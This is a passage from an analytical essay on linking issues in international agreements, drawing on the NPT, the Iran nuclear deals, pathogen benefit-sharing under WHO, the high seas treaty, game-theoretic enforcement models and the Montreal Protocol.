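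The promises exchanged in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are hard to weigh against each other. Inspectors can check whether a state is diverting uranium this year, but the disarmament promise in Article VI has no deadline and no agreed measure of progress. States without nuclear weapons therefore have to keep their promise from the first day, while they wait for the nuclear powers to fulfil theirs. But they also benefit from their neighbours' promises not to acquire the weapons, whatever the nuclear powers do. That helps explain why so many governments complain about the bargain but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

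States without nuclear weapons had strong leverage once, at a 1995 conference in New York. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether it would continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension and probably had the votes. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a divided vote that would leave a large minority resentful. He assembled a package of indefinite extension, a stronger review process and a set of principles on disarmament. The principles called for a nuclear test ban by 1996, talks on ending production of nuclear material for weapons, and systematic efforts to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution, which Arab states had demanded, supported a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The conference adopted the package and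 the resolution without a vote.

The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took legal effect at once, but the commitments that accompanied it were political, so governments could neglect them without breaking a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Talks on banning the production of fissile material for weapons stalled in the Conference on Disarmament, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. After 1995, the states without nuclear weapons could protest but could no longer let the treaty expire.

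The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, so the complaint that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain is a little too simple. But most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and the last of their treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

Two months later the parties held their eleventh review conference, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the draft grew steadily weaker on disarmament. The final version no longer mentioned the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START or a policy of no first use. It also dropped the principle, central to the 1995 bargain, that extending the treaty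 indefinitely does not let the nuclear powers keep their weapons indefinitely. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove commitments to specific action.

The document finally failed over Iran, not disarmament. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also identifies the Iran conflict as the main cause. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, agreement seemed within reach until the end, with only a few issues left. That suggests many states without nuclear weapons would have accepted the weak text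 on disarmament, if unhappily.

On the last day, the United States tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by having them adopted as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia refused and China objected to separating one part of the package. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, found no consensus, so those paragraphs failed with the rest. The treaty's obligations still stand, and the parties will hold their next review conference in 2031.

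### The narrow deal with Iran

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was much narrower. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections, and the six powers lifted the sanctions they had imposed over that programme. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The negotiators left out Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal called on Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, but this was only a request and was not part of the deal.

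Barack Obama's officials had good reasons for keeping the other issues out of the talks. Russia and China had joined the sanctions because of the nuclear programme and might not have supported them over missiles. Iran had no modern air force and regarded its missiles as its main defence, so it would have demanded very large concessions in return for limiting them. If the talks had covered regional conduct, Iran could have offered help against Islamic State, for example, in exchange for a few thousand more centrifuges. The missiles would matter far more if Iran had nuclear warheads to put on them, so it made sense to deal with the warheads first.

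Critics replied that sanctions were the West's best leverage on every subject and that the deal used much of it on the nuclear issue alone. Iran could use the money it recovered to pay for missiles and militias. The narrow scope also left Israel, the Gulf monarchies and many members of Congress with little reason to defend the agreement, since the threats they felt most directly remained.

Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues report that his administration complained both that the agreement left out missiles and Iran's regional role and that its nuclear limits were too weak. A wider deal might therefore also have failed to satisfy him. IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it began to exceed them as American sanctions tightened. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The narrow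 agreement limited Iran's nuclear program for as long as both sides carried it out, though its critics can answer that an agreement a new president can abandon so easily was incomplete.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting them. After talks on restoring the deal failed, the UN sanctions that the deal had suspended came back into force, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again. This time Washington pursued nuclear and non-nuclear aims together. A White House statement from April, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), listed them as destroying Iran's missiles and navy, cutting its support for armed groups and keeping it from ever having a nuclear weapon.

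The memorandum the two governments signed in June dropped most of that. Axios' *READ* (2026), a transcript of the text, has nothing on missiles or armed groups outside Lebanon, where it declares an end to military operations. It provides for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, ending the American naval blockade and negotiating a final deal within 60 days. Paragraph 13 limits those talks to the subjects already listed. Iran's foreign ministry said immediately afterwards that it would not discuss its defences "in any way, in any process or with any party", according to Arab News' *Iran says missile program not part of talks with US* (2026). When asked about Iran's missiles, Trump said it would be "a little bit unfair" for Iran to have none when other countries did, according to TradeArabia's *US Iran MoU 14 points that will end the conflict*.

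Washington's commitments in the 2026 memorandum covered more issues than Iran's. The 2015 deal left out terrorism and missiles, and Washington kept its sanctions over both. In 2026 it agreed to end "all types of sanctions" as part of a final deal, and to work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* objects that this money would help Iran rebuild its missile and drone forces without any limit on them. RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One; The US-Iran Memorandum Risks Permanent Crisis* asks why the Gulf states would help pay for reconstruction if Iran's conduct towards them did not change. Both objections are stronger than they would have been in 2015, because Washington's concessions now cover subjects on which Iran has promised nothing.

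The nuclear terms were also much looser. The 2015 agreement set exact limits, while the memorandum left enrichment to later talks and specified only a minimum method for handling the existing stockpile, which was to dilute it under IAEA supervision. The Carnegie Endowment argues that in almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran, precise terms have worked better than vague ones, even when they were more permissive. A narrow scope gives negotiators time to agree on precise terms but doesn't ensure that they will.

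The 60 days ran out in August with no final deal, and in September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. This tied inspections Iran was already required to allow under the NPT to everything else in dispute. Indirect talks through Qatar ended in early November with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish with no breakthrough* (2026). That month, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

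The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vice President JD Vance from the Iran talks to domestic matters. The next day, the IAEA reported regular traffic at the tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its enriched uranium, and asked again to count what was there. Members of the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader were among those calling for the country to reconsider its NPT membership, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) by the state broadcaster Press TV.

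### Trade offers in alliance talks

Single cases like these cannot show how the talks would have gone without the link. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses a larger sample of 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that included at least one European power. Historians had good lists of the alliances that formed but not of the talks that failed, so Poast searched diplomatic histories for the failures. Of the 308 negotiations, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not.

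Poast chose economic cooperation as the second issue because governments could easily have negotiated it separately. Governments offered trade concessions in just 12 of the 308 negotiations, and aid in 8. To estimate the effect of a trade offer, Poast paired negotiations that had one with similar negotiations that did not, based on features such as army size, the number of states and whether they shared borders, and compared how often each group reached agreement. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's dissertation, estimates that a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945.

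That figure is probably too high. Historians write less about failed talks, so they may have missed some trade offers that came to nothing. After allowing for such gaps, Poast put the effect at 23 points at most. For the period before 1860, when most European governments did not yet see freer trade as something to gain, the estimate was a fall of 51 points. Poast advises great caution with this result because the sample is so small.

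The estimate for the later period also calls for caution, because it rests on at most a dozen trade offers, and one or two talks ending differently would change it a lot. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when they badly wanted the alliance, and matching on the size of armies can't correct for that. The category of linkage offers is also rather mixed. In 1816 Spain asked Britain to help put down rebellions in its colonies, and Britain replied that Spain would first have to open them to trade, which Spain refused to do. Poast counts this as an offer of linkage, but for Spain it was an added condition.

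Such offers were rare. About two-fifths of the talks failed, and in nearly all of those the histories mention no attempt to add trade or aid. Poast suggests that trade concessions were unpopular at home and hard to administer. A government might also have feared that offering one would make it look desperate.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested whether alliances with trade provisions held, using buffer states, which lie between two recent or current enemies, as Poland did between Germany and the Soviet Union. Allies have strong reasons to abandon such a country when war comes. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than those in other alliances. They also faced fewer attacks and more often escaped invasion and occupation.

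A trade clause gives an ally something to lose if the buffer state falls, and it may persuade a would-be attacker that the ally will fight. But a government might add the clause only for a country it already intends to defend, in which case the clause shows the commitment but doesn't strengthen it. Poast regards buffer states as a hard case and concludes that if linkage works for them, it should work almost anywhere. That doesn't quite follow for arms control, because an ally that trades with a buffer state profits from its survival, while the Soviet Union gained nothing comparable from letting its citizens emigrate. Once it had decided it could do without lower tariffs, it had no reason to issue the exit visas Jackson wanted.

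## Paying for restraint with shared benefits

In some packages, a state's reward comes from the thing it supplies or agrees to protect, whereas the tariffs that Henry Jackson offered Moscow had nothing to do with emigration. A country that sends a dangerous virus abroad, for example, may get some of the vaccine that companies make from it. This is benefit-sharing, which means giving other states resources, access or income from a technology or resource that they do not control. The two halves of such a deal are more closely related than textiles and Okinawa were, but they rarely happen at the same time, and much of the argument is about who has to go first.

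### Indonesia's bird flu samples

For half a century, countries sent samples of new influenza viruses to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories used the samples to track the virus and to prepare strains, which vaccine makers received for free. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had been hit hard by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) recounts that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO had also acknowledged that patent applicants were claiming modified versions of shared samples without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries were giving away viruses and could not afford the products made from them.

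Because influenza viruses keep changing, old samples could not replace new ones, so Indonesia's leverage lasted as long as the outbreak did. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards making and stockpiling vaccine. This did not end the standoff, perhaps because the grant gave Indonesia no claim on anyone's vaccine in a pandemic. That May, WHO's members asked its director-general to work out terms for sharing both viruses and benefits. Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali in September but kept to its position.

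The talks had still not produced an agreement when H1N1 swine flu spread around the world in 2009. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* describes how the dispute over access then flared up again. Rich countries had ordered much of the early vaccine in advance, roughly as Indonesia had predicted.

### The influenza framework of 2011

In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries are to promptly send the network samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. WHO's *Influenza* describes two benefits in return, an annual payment from industry and contracts that give WHO a share of vaccines, antivirals and diagnostic tests in the next flu pandemic. The payment covers half the network's running costs and was about $28 million a year when it began. A vaccine maker that receives samples chooses at least two commitments from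 a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its output to WHO or reserving at least 10 percent at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate either figure between 5 and 20 percent.

The framework is not a treaty, so it does not legally oblige a government to keep sending samples, but the companies' contracts with WHO are binding.

According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the framework has raised $350 million and supported 86 countries. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, some with research institutions that make no vaccine, and has secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. This is a large improvement on 2007, when poor countries could not count on any supply, but the share is small given that more than four-fifths of the world's people live in developing countries.

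The money has arrived, but the promised vaccine has not, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. When one comes, a government could block exports from a factory on its territory, even if the company has signed an agreement to supply the vaccine. India, a main supplier to the scheme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, halted most vaccine exports for much of 2021.

The contracts also depend on companies needing samples from the network. In 2019 WHO's members amended the standard contract to make clear that some indirect uses of the samples also require a contract (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2022). A company that works only from a virus's published genetic sequence may still not need a sample.

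### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

After COVID-19, governments tried to make a similar bargain for other diseases. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. Article 12 puts the rapid sharing of pathogens and their genetic sequences "on an equal footing" with the sharing of benefits (WHO, 2025). In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a targeted 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them, donating at least half of that and reserving the rest at affordable prices.

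Negotiators left the details of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). No state can sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, an arrangement that the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2026) calls uncommon in international law. Sixty countries must then join before it takes effect (Greenup and Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*, 2025).

The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them up to one more year. By mid-November they had held nine rounds without agreement, though the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They plan further rounds in January, February and March and hope to finish by May 2027.

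About 100 low- and middle-income countries want guaranteed access to products in return for sharing pathogens quickly, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold*. They want every manufacturer that uses the sharing system to sign a standard contract. The European Union's chief negotiator has criticised this as a "transactional approach". *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Indonesia's reply that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

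The two sides proposed rival designs in July 2026, and Cullinan (2026) compares them in *Pandemic Talks*. The European slides, *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), stress that no country would have to share openly.

| | African federated model | EU hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data goes | It stays with the country or region that supplied it | The supplying country chooses between open and more restricted routes |
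| What a manufacturer must accept | A data access agreement and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, before it gets access | Duties that vary with the type of user and the kind of emergency |
| Main objection | It could slow research during an outbreak | A company could obtain data without owing anything |

The African proposal responds to the worry about speed by citing a European genomics project that it says works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. This eases concern about computing time, but less so about how long a country might take to approve a request. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the hybrid model, arguing that the annex cannot oblige states to share while letting users decide whether to take on any duties in return.

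Scientists already share pathogen sequences on different terms. In this year's outbreaks, Swiss-based researchers published a hantavirus sequence without restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers published an Ebola sequence on terms that limited its use. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* cites these cases as evidence that no single system can govern every database.

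Governments also disagree about whether companies' payments should only cover the cost of running the system or should rise with sales. The EU has moved some way towards sharing products in international health emergencies that fall short of a pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that, after the September round, negotiators had still not settled what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential or whom an expert advisory group should report to.

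Governments left the hardest exchange for last, which let them adopt a text in 2025 with a 20 percent target as a starting point for the later talks. But adopting the text also settled most of the issues they could have traded. A government that might have accepted stricter contracts in return for weaker language on technology transfer can't easily make that trade now, because the assembly has already adopted the language. The annex therefore has to satisfy both sides more or less by itself.

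The bar on signing protects developing countries from repeating the experience of 1995, when states without nuclear weapons permanently extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for commitments that others could neglect. Rich countries can't secure a duty to share pathogens and then neglect the benefits they promised in return. But the bar also means that the rest of the agreement, including its provisions on supply chains and local production, binds nobody in the meantime.

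Delay has also given some countries another option. The United States, which took no part in the final negotiations in 2025, had signed nearly three dozen bilateral health agreements by late April 2026. These would require countries to send it samples and data in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares such deals to termites in a house still under construction. Governments have a clear reason to sign them, since they offer a poor country money now instead of a share of vaccines in some future pandemic. But each deal gives American companies another possible way to obtain pathogens without a WHO contract, which makes the multilateral bargain less valuable to everyone else.

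### The high seas agreement

Indonesia could refuse to hand over a virus, but no country controls access to the high seas. Any state with a research ship can collect sponges or microbes there, and companies may use the organisms' genes in drugs or cosmetics. States without such ships therefore had no samples to withhold, but they could withhold support for a new treaty, which the EU and others wanted partly to create marine protected areas.

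In 2011 a United Nations working group recommended that governments treat four subjects "together and as a whole": marine genetic resources and the sharing of their benefits, protected areas and similar measures, environmental impact assessments, and help with skills and technology. Governments adopted the resulting treaty, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in June 2023. Morocco became the sixtieth country to ratify it in September 2025, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026.

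All parties must assess planned activities that may harm the high seas and respect the protected areas they create. In return for these limits, the treaty offers two kinds of benefit from genetic resources. Parties must ensure that expeditions give notice of planned collecting, normally six months ahead, and that researchers make samples and sequence data available, generally within three years of starting to use them. Developed countries must also pay into a special fund each year an amount equal to half their contribution to the treaty's budget.

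Negotiators could not agree in 2023 on what companies should pay if they sold a product, so they left the decision for later, as also happened with the Pandemic Agreement. The parties may choose a percentage of sales, payments at set stages or something else. If they cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can decide, although any party may delay the new terms for itself by up to four years.

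Unlike the Pandemic Agreement, the high seas treaty did not have to wait for this decision, because developed countries keep making the annual payments until the parties agree on a replacement. A default like this gives both sides something while they argue about the rest. It was probably easier to agree on a default for marine genes, which have brought in little money so far, than it would be for vaccines in a pandemic.

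The parties must hold their first conference by January 2027, and they can't create protected areas until they do. The reporting duties are already in force. Countries that don't join have no obligations under the treaty, and it has no way to stop their ships from collecting.

### When to pay, how much and for how long

Suppose sharing a pathogen immediately costs a country 2 in lost trade and tourism, and it expects vaccines worth 5 if a pandemic follows and the manufacturers keep their promises. The country should share only if it thinks the chance of receiving the vaccines is above 40 percent. If the others pay 1 of the 5 in advance, the country's initial loss falls to 1 and it can still receive 4 later, so a chance above 25 percent is enough. Advance payment matters most when the country sharing the pathogen doubts that the other side will deliver, as most developing countries did after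 COVID-19.

The risk for the payer is that the recipient takes the money and then refuses to share. Smaller payments over many years reduce this risk. The influenza framework, the high seas agreement, and the fund that helps poorer countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer all use them. Yearly payments also fund laboratories before an emergency, when the laboratories can still help prevent one.

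A fixed share of production is worth more than a general promise to help, because a company cannot meet it with whatever is left after filling rich customers' orders. The scheme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. Without the words "as it makes them", a manufacturer could wait until the last months of a pandemic to supply its 20 percent.

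But the amount of vaccine WHO receives depends on how many companies sign up. If the participating manufacturers make half of the world's vaccine, a 20 percent share gives WHO 10 percent of the total. Companies have less reason to sign if they can get what they need elsewhere. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, Brazil's laws on genetic material held up access to Zika virus samples in 2016 until the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it.

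Designers also have to decide whether a recipient can keep the benefit after breaking the agreement. The giver can stop annual payments or deliveries of nuclear fuel, but it can't take back training or finished laboratories. Revocable benefits, such as payments and fuel, give the recipient a continuing reason to comply, but they also leave it exposed if the giver stops supplying them for some other reason.

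The pathogen deals are unbalanced because a country that publishes a genetic sequence can never take it back, while the vaccines it hopes to receive are months away at best. The Pandemic Agreement requires all parts of the PABS system to start operating at the same time, but vaccines would still arrive later than samples. To address this imbalance, developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before getting access to samples and sequences.

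Vaccines are also a poor benefit to revoke, because if WHO cut off a country that had withheld samples, the disease would spread there and then to everyone else. The agreement distributes the products by public health risk and need, so a country's share does not depend on how many pathogens it has supplied.

### Whether the duty was owed anyway

Many critics think nobody should have to offer benefits in return for this kind of cooperation. The American delegation told the World Health Assembly in 2007 that the revised International Health Regulations, WHO's main treaty on outbreaks, required every country to share virus samples "without preconditions". *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* calls Indonesia's refusal to share samples distressing and potentially dangerous. Rewarding a country for doing its duty may also teach others to neglect theirs. Fidler concludes that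 the 2007 resolution showed countries how useful it was to withhold samples.

The legal claim was weaker than the American statement suggested. The regulations oblige states to give WHO "public health information", and Fidler sets out the argument that this does not include a physical virus. The regulations mention biological substances separately, in an article on transport, and an early draft listed information and samples separately. He also gives the opposing argument that surveillance makes little sense without samples. Indonesia's claim to own the virus also has problems, because it relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which protects resources that countries have conserved and cultivated, whereas Indonesia was trying to get rid of H5N1.

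Compensation is a better argument for sharing benefits than ownership. Finding an outbreak costs money, and reporting it can cost far more. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. If other countries gain from an early warning, repaying the country that bears the cost is fair and probably makes the next warning more likely. This holds even if the country had a duty to report, just as a witness with a legal duty to testify can still claim travel expenses. But the compensation argument justifies covering the costs of reporting more clearly than it justifies a percentage of sales.

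To respect both views, Fidler suggests that countries could be required to share samples for risk assessment, which everyone needs immediately, but still bargain over their use in commercial products. The influenza framework comes close to this: laboratories in its network exchange viruses without paying, but companies outside it must sign a contract.

The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International would go further and separate the two completely, Cullinan reports. Pathogens and data would circulate freely, and governments would not let a company register or sell a pandemic product until it had a binding supply agreement with WHO. The plan would probably bind more companies than either model now under negotiation, because a manufacturer can often find a sequence elsewhere but cannot avoid the regulator in a country where it wants to sell. But developing countries would have to give up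 control over samples and rely on the governments with the largest drug markets, including the EU, to make companies provide the benefits.

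## Making states keep a linked agreement

No authority can compel governments to keep an agreement the way a regulator can compel a company. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that accept its jurisdiction. The WTO can authorise an injured member to retaliate, but it can't force the offender to comply. Each government therefore has to find the agreement worth keeping. Linking issues can help, because a state that cheats on one then risks losing the others too. But linkage can also cause an agreement to fail when it would have survived on its own.

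### When cheating pays

Economists usually treat an agreement as a game that the same states repeat every period, such as a year. A state that cheats gains d once, before the others react by ending cooperation, and then loses c in every later period. If it weights each period r times as much as the one before, where r is between 0 and 1, its future losses total rc + r²c + r³c + … = rc/(1−r). The state keeps the agreement if d is no larger than this total.

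The weight r depends on both patience and the chance that the game continues for another period. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, multiplies an ordinary discount factor by that chance. A minister who expects to lose office next year has a low r, and so does a government that expects solar power to make a treaty on coal irrelevant.

If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

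| Agreement | Gain from cheating (d) | Future loss (4 × c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 alone (d = 10, c = 2) | 10 | 8 | Fails |
| Issue 2 alone (d = 3, c = 2) | 3 | 8 | Holds, with 5 to spare |
| Both, linked | 13 | 16 | Both hold |
| Issue 2 alone, if d = 7 | 7 | 8 | Holds, with 1 to spare |
| Both, linked, if d = 7 on issue 2 | 17 | 16 | Both fail |

If cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats at all may as well cheat on both. A linked agreement can therefore hold as long as each state would lose more in total from the end of cooperation than it would gain from cheating on both issues, even if this isn't true of each issue separately. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked this out in 1990 for firms that fix prices in several markets. Giancarlo Spagnolo applied the idea to governments in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International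 Policy Cooperation*.

The linked agreement in the last row fails because it requires both issues in full or nothing. Limão proves that in his model, governments that may punish across issues can sustain everything they could sustain with separate penalties. Without the all-or-nothing rule, the governments in the example could drop issue 1 and keep issue 2. They could also ask for half as much on issue 1, which would lower its d to 5 and its c to 1. The linked total would then be 12 against 12, so both issues would just hold, although even half of issue 1 would fail alone.

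A link that works today can also fail later. If r falls to 0.75, the multiplier drops to 3, and the package that passed at 13 against 16 now fails at 13 against 12. Issue 2 would still have passed on its own, at 3 against 6.

The test assumes that the other states notice cheating immediately. If they take two years, the cheating state gains 13 in each year, worth 23.4 in total after discounting the second, and its future losses fall from 16 to 12.8. Linkage doesn't make a breach easier to detect, although it increases the penalty.

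### When linking adds something new

In the successful example, issue 2 had 5 to spare and issue 1 was 2 short, so linking only moved slack from issue 2 to issue 1. This is why Maggi found no gain from linking two identical issues. Linking identical issues raises the temptation and the penalty together, as Conconi explains in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (2018).

Moving slack from one issue to another can make the agreement on the first issue worse. Limão's model has two similar countries that set tariffs and pollution taxes. If the two policies don't affect each other and tariffs are easier to enforce, linking them leads the countries to tax pollution more heavily but also to accept higher tariffs. Starting from free trade, a very small tariff does almost no harm and makes cheating less tempting, which leaves some slack to support the pollution tax. Both countries gain overall,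 but people who buy imported goods pay more. Limão regards this as a formal justification for the fear that environmental rules in the WTO would weaken free trade. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Owen Phillips and Charles Mason, in which linking two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

Linking does more than move slack between issues when a state gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone. Suppose the separate gains are 10 and 7, but cheating on both brings only 15. The state then faces a gain of 15 against a loss of 16, so the package that failed before now holds. This can happen in Limão's model because raising the tariff on cars enlarges a country's own car industry. The larger industry pollutes more, which makes cutting the pollution tax at the same time less attractive.

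Linkage can create enforcement only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care about it a good deal, and the industries that compete with imports are not too powerful. Limão thinks it is unlikely to do so for poor countries that give pollution little weight. Strong industry lobbies can also remove the effect in rich countries, and those lobbies are often among the groups calling for penalties on foreign producers.

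Spagnolo and Limão disagree less than their terms suggest. Spagnolo finds that linkage adds enforcement when the issues are "substitutes", while Limão requires policies that are "complements". The labels differ because a state in Limão's model cheats by raising its tariff and lowering its pollution tax. In both models, states gain from linkage when success on one issue makes failure on the other easier to bear. When each issue instead makes the other more valuable, Spagnolo recommends giving them to separate, independent agencies.

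Linking may add nothing if the pollution stays inside the country that produces it. Conconi reports that Josh Ederington reached this result for the case where cheating ends cooperation permanently. A government might still use lax pollution rules to help its exporters, but tariffs are already the best tool for dealing with that. Ederington's *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements* (2002) concludes that linking trade and domestic policy may bring smaller benefits than people commonly think.

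A state can also avoid the penalty by never signing, and it still gets much of the benefit if the agreement protects the air or the climate.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known answer to that problem is in the 1987 treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. A country outside the treaty would have received the same protection from ultraviolet light as the members. Its factories could also have taken the customers that the members' factories gave up.

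Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol penalized countries for staying out by restricting their trade with members. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. The original text applied the export ban only to developing-country members, but a later amendment extended it to all members. Members also banned imports from non-members of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered adding goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

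The amended text on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* page includes two less famous provisions. The first lets members trade with an outsider if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has reported its data. The ban therefore works against states that don't limit the chemicals, and a government that was unable to join, such as Taiwan's, could escape it by complying. The second defines a non-party separately for each substance. A country that joined in 1987 but rejects the controls on a newer chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so the ban can still apply to it.

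Negotiators weren't sure that the trade restrictions were legal. In an oral history from ADST, an association that records American diplomats' memories, a participant says that people were unclear how the restrictions would fit with the GATT. No government ever brought a formal challenge, and the question mattered less as fewer states remained outside the agreement.

The ban put little pressure on China and India, which had large populations and were building their own CFC industries. They refused to join without money to switch to other chemicals. In June 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals also got ten extra years to meet the controls. The fund has supported more than 8,600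 projects, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024).

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 members around the turn of the century, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues argue that countries joined to avoid losing access to the large markets. Outsiders could trade the controlled chemicals only with other outsiders, so staying out became costlier as more countries joined.

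The dates suggest that both the penalty and the money mattered. The ratification list in LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* shows Brazil and Chile joining in March 1990, just after the import ban started and three months before the members agreed on the fund, while China waited for the fund. But governments were already discussing aid in March 1990, and a few dates aren't enough to separate the effects of the ban and the fund.

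The treaty also required less than most climate proposals do. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists other reasons for its success, including reasonable substitutes for CFCs and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states had reason to act even if others did not. In the cheating condition, d was already small, so a modest penalty was enough.

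When members fell behind, the others combined help with restrictions. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members supported foreign aid to close its plants but limited where it could export the chemicals in the meantime. Russia stopped production in 2000, several years late.

The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that the members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The members are also reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and strongly warm the climate, under an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016. The trade ban for HFCs doesn't start until 2033, yet more than 160 states have already joined the amendment. These states are cooperating before the ban takes effect, though they may be doing so because they expect it.

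Funding is less secure. Experts had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). When the members met in Kigali again in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The Secretariat calls the sum adequate, although it is at most 57 percent of the estimate. If the fund runs short, developing countries will have less to lose by missing their targets.

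At the same meeting, members discussed HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas that is mostly a by-product of making other chemicals. Atmospheric measurements show more of it than governments report emitting. The members encouraged one another to share measurements but couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. They can't penalise anyone for the unreported emissions until they know where the gas is coming from.

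### Climate clubs

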